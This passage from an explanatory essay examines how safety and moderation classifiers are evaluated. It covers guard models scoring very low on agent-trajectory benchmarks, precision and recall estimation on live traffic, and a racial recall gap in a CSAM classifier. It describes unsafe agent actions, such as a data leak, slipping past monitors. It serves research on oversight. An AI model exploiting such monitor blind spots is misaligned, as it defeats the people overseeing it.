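The Wikipedia tests probably understate how often moderation systems flag harmless text. Chen and colleagues had removed any filler that at least one of a set of guard models flagged, so the remaining text was unusually easy to classify as harmless.

### Records of what an agent did

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The record of a task, often called a trajectory, contains the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the tools' output. A leak of private data may appear in the trajectory as one ordinary-looking command among dozens of harmless ones.

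*UniGuard* tests whether prompt and response classifiers can judge such records. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat but 9.8 on ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories. Larger models scored no higher on ATBench, with 8.3 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 7.3 for Llama Guard 3. If half of the trajectories are unsafe, an F1 of 9.8 means the small model caught between 5% and 10% of the unsafe ones.

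The researchers then took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, keeping the original prompts and responses where available. They had a language model turn the cases into conversations and records of agents working alone or together. They fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard model on the originals and the new versions, and rewarded it for representing different forms of the same case similarly. Its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4, close to GPT-5.2's 66.5, while its ToxicChat score stayed at 74.6.

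The gain suggests that much of the original failure came from the unfamiliar format, because the cases came from ordinary prompt and response datasets. But the rewriting also added ways for agents to go wrong, so the model learned new kinds of harm along with the new format. The F1 of 66.4 is also slightly below the 66.7 that a classifier would score by flagging everything on a test that is half unsafe. The low scores are therefore clearer evidence than the high one, and they show that classifiers that do well on prompts can miss nearly all unsafe behaviour by agents. The training records are synthetic, and the researchers warn that real ones may be more complicated.

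### Measuring performance on live traffic

Operators can avoid unrepresentative test sets by measuring a classifier on their own traffic. Reviewers can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of only 400 flagged messages.

Estimating recall requires reading many more messages because harmful ones are rare. If a classifier has 80% recall and a harm appears in 0.17% of messages, as hate did in OpenAI's 2022 sample, about one unflagged message in 2,900 is a harmful one it missed. Reviewers would have to read roughly 29,000 unflagged messages, about ten of them harmful, to estimate recall to within ten points. For threatening hate, which appeared in 0.03% of messages, they would have to read more than 160,000.

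There is a cheaper measurement for an operator that only wants to replace an old classifier with a new one. Both run on the same traffic, and reviewers check samples of what each flags:

new recall / old recall = (new flags × new precision) / (old flags × old precision)

The number of harmful messages cancels out, so nobody has to read unflagged traffic. But the result is only a ratio, so if both classifiers miss the same half of the harmful messages, it is 1 and the misses go undetected.

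A recent example comes from image moderation rather than chat. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) reports offline evaluation, on a fixed set of labelled images, separately from online evaluation, on images that users upload. According to the main online estimate, given in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those the existing tool flagged. These figures agree with the formula, since 0.52 × 2 is about 1, but they don't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

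Labelled test images can reveal cases that a classifier misses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A review of flagged uploads could not have revealed this gap, because the missed images would not have been among them. But labelled images from past cases may differ from what users upload now, so testing on them cannot replace reviewing flagged uploads.

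Even precision measured in live use does not transfer from one service to another. Reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. Another partner, invideo AI, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The partners counted different outcomes, and their users probably differ too.

OpenAI has published fewer text evaluations of this kind since Markov and colleagues' 2022 test on production traffic. Its reported scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and its current moderation tool come mainly from public datasets.

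### Why outsiders can't easily check

Outside researchers can send their own texts to a company's moderation tool, as Le Jeune and colleagues did. This doesn't show how well the tool works on messages from the company's users, which the researchers can't see. Masking names and phone numbers so that those messages could be shared would only partly protect users' privacy, since people describe their illnesses, jobs and relationships in ways that can identify them.

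Privacy is a bigger obstacle to measuring recall than to measuring precision. A company can justify having someone review a message that a classifier flagged as a threat. Estimating recall in the example above requires reading 29,000 messages that gave no cause for suspicion, nearly all of them harmless. Using a second model to predict a classifier's errors, as in *CorrectGuard*, avoids having people read the messages but has not produced reliable accuracy estimates.

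Companies also have reasons to keep results private, and Rodriguez and colleagues mention fear of criticism and legal liability. They note that other developers of child safety classifiers do not publish model cards, so it is impossible to know whether those developers' tools have the same racial gap.

Chatbot companies could partly follow the way OpenAI developed the image classifier. OpenAI trained and evaluated it on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so the images did not have to become public. A chatbot company could let an independent auditor draw a random sample inside its own systems, label it under a published policy and release only the counts. The auditor would still have to read private conversations, so users would need to be told and be able to refuse. If people with something to hide refused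 more often, the sample would contain too few harmful conversations, and the recall estimate could also be wrong.
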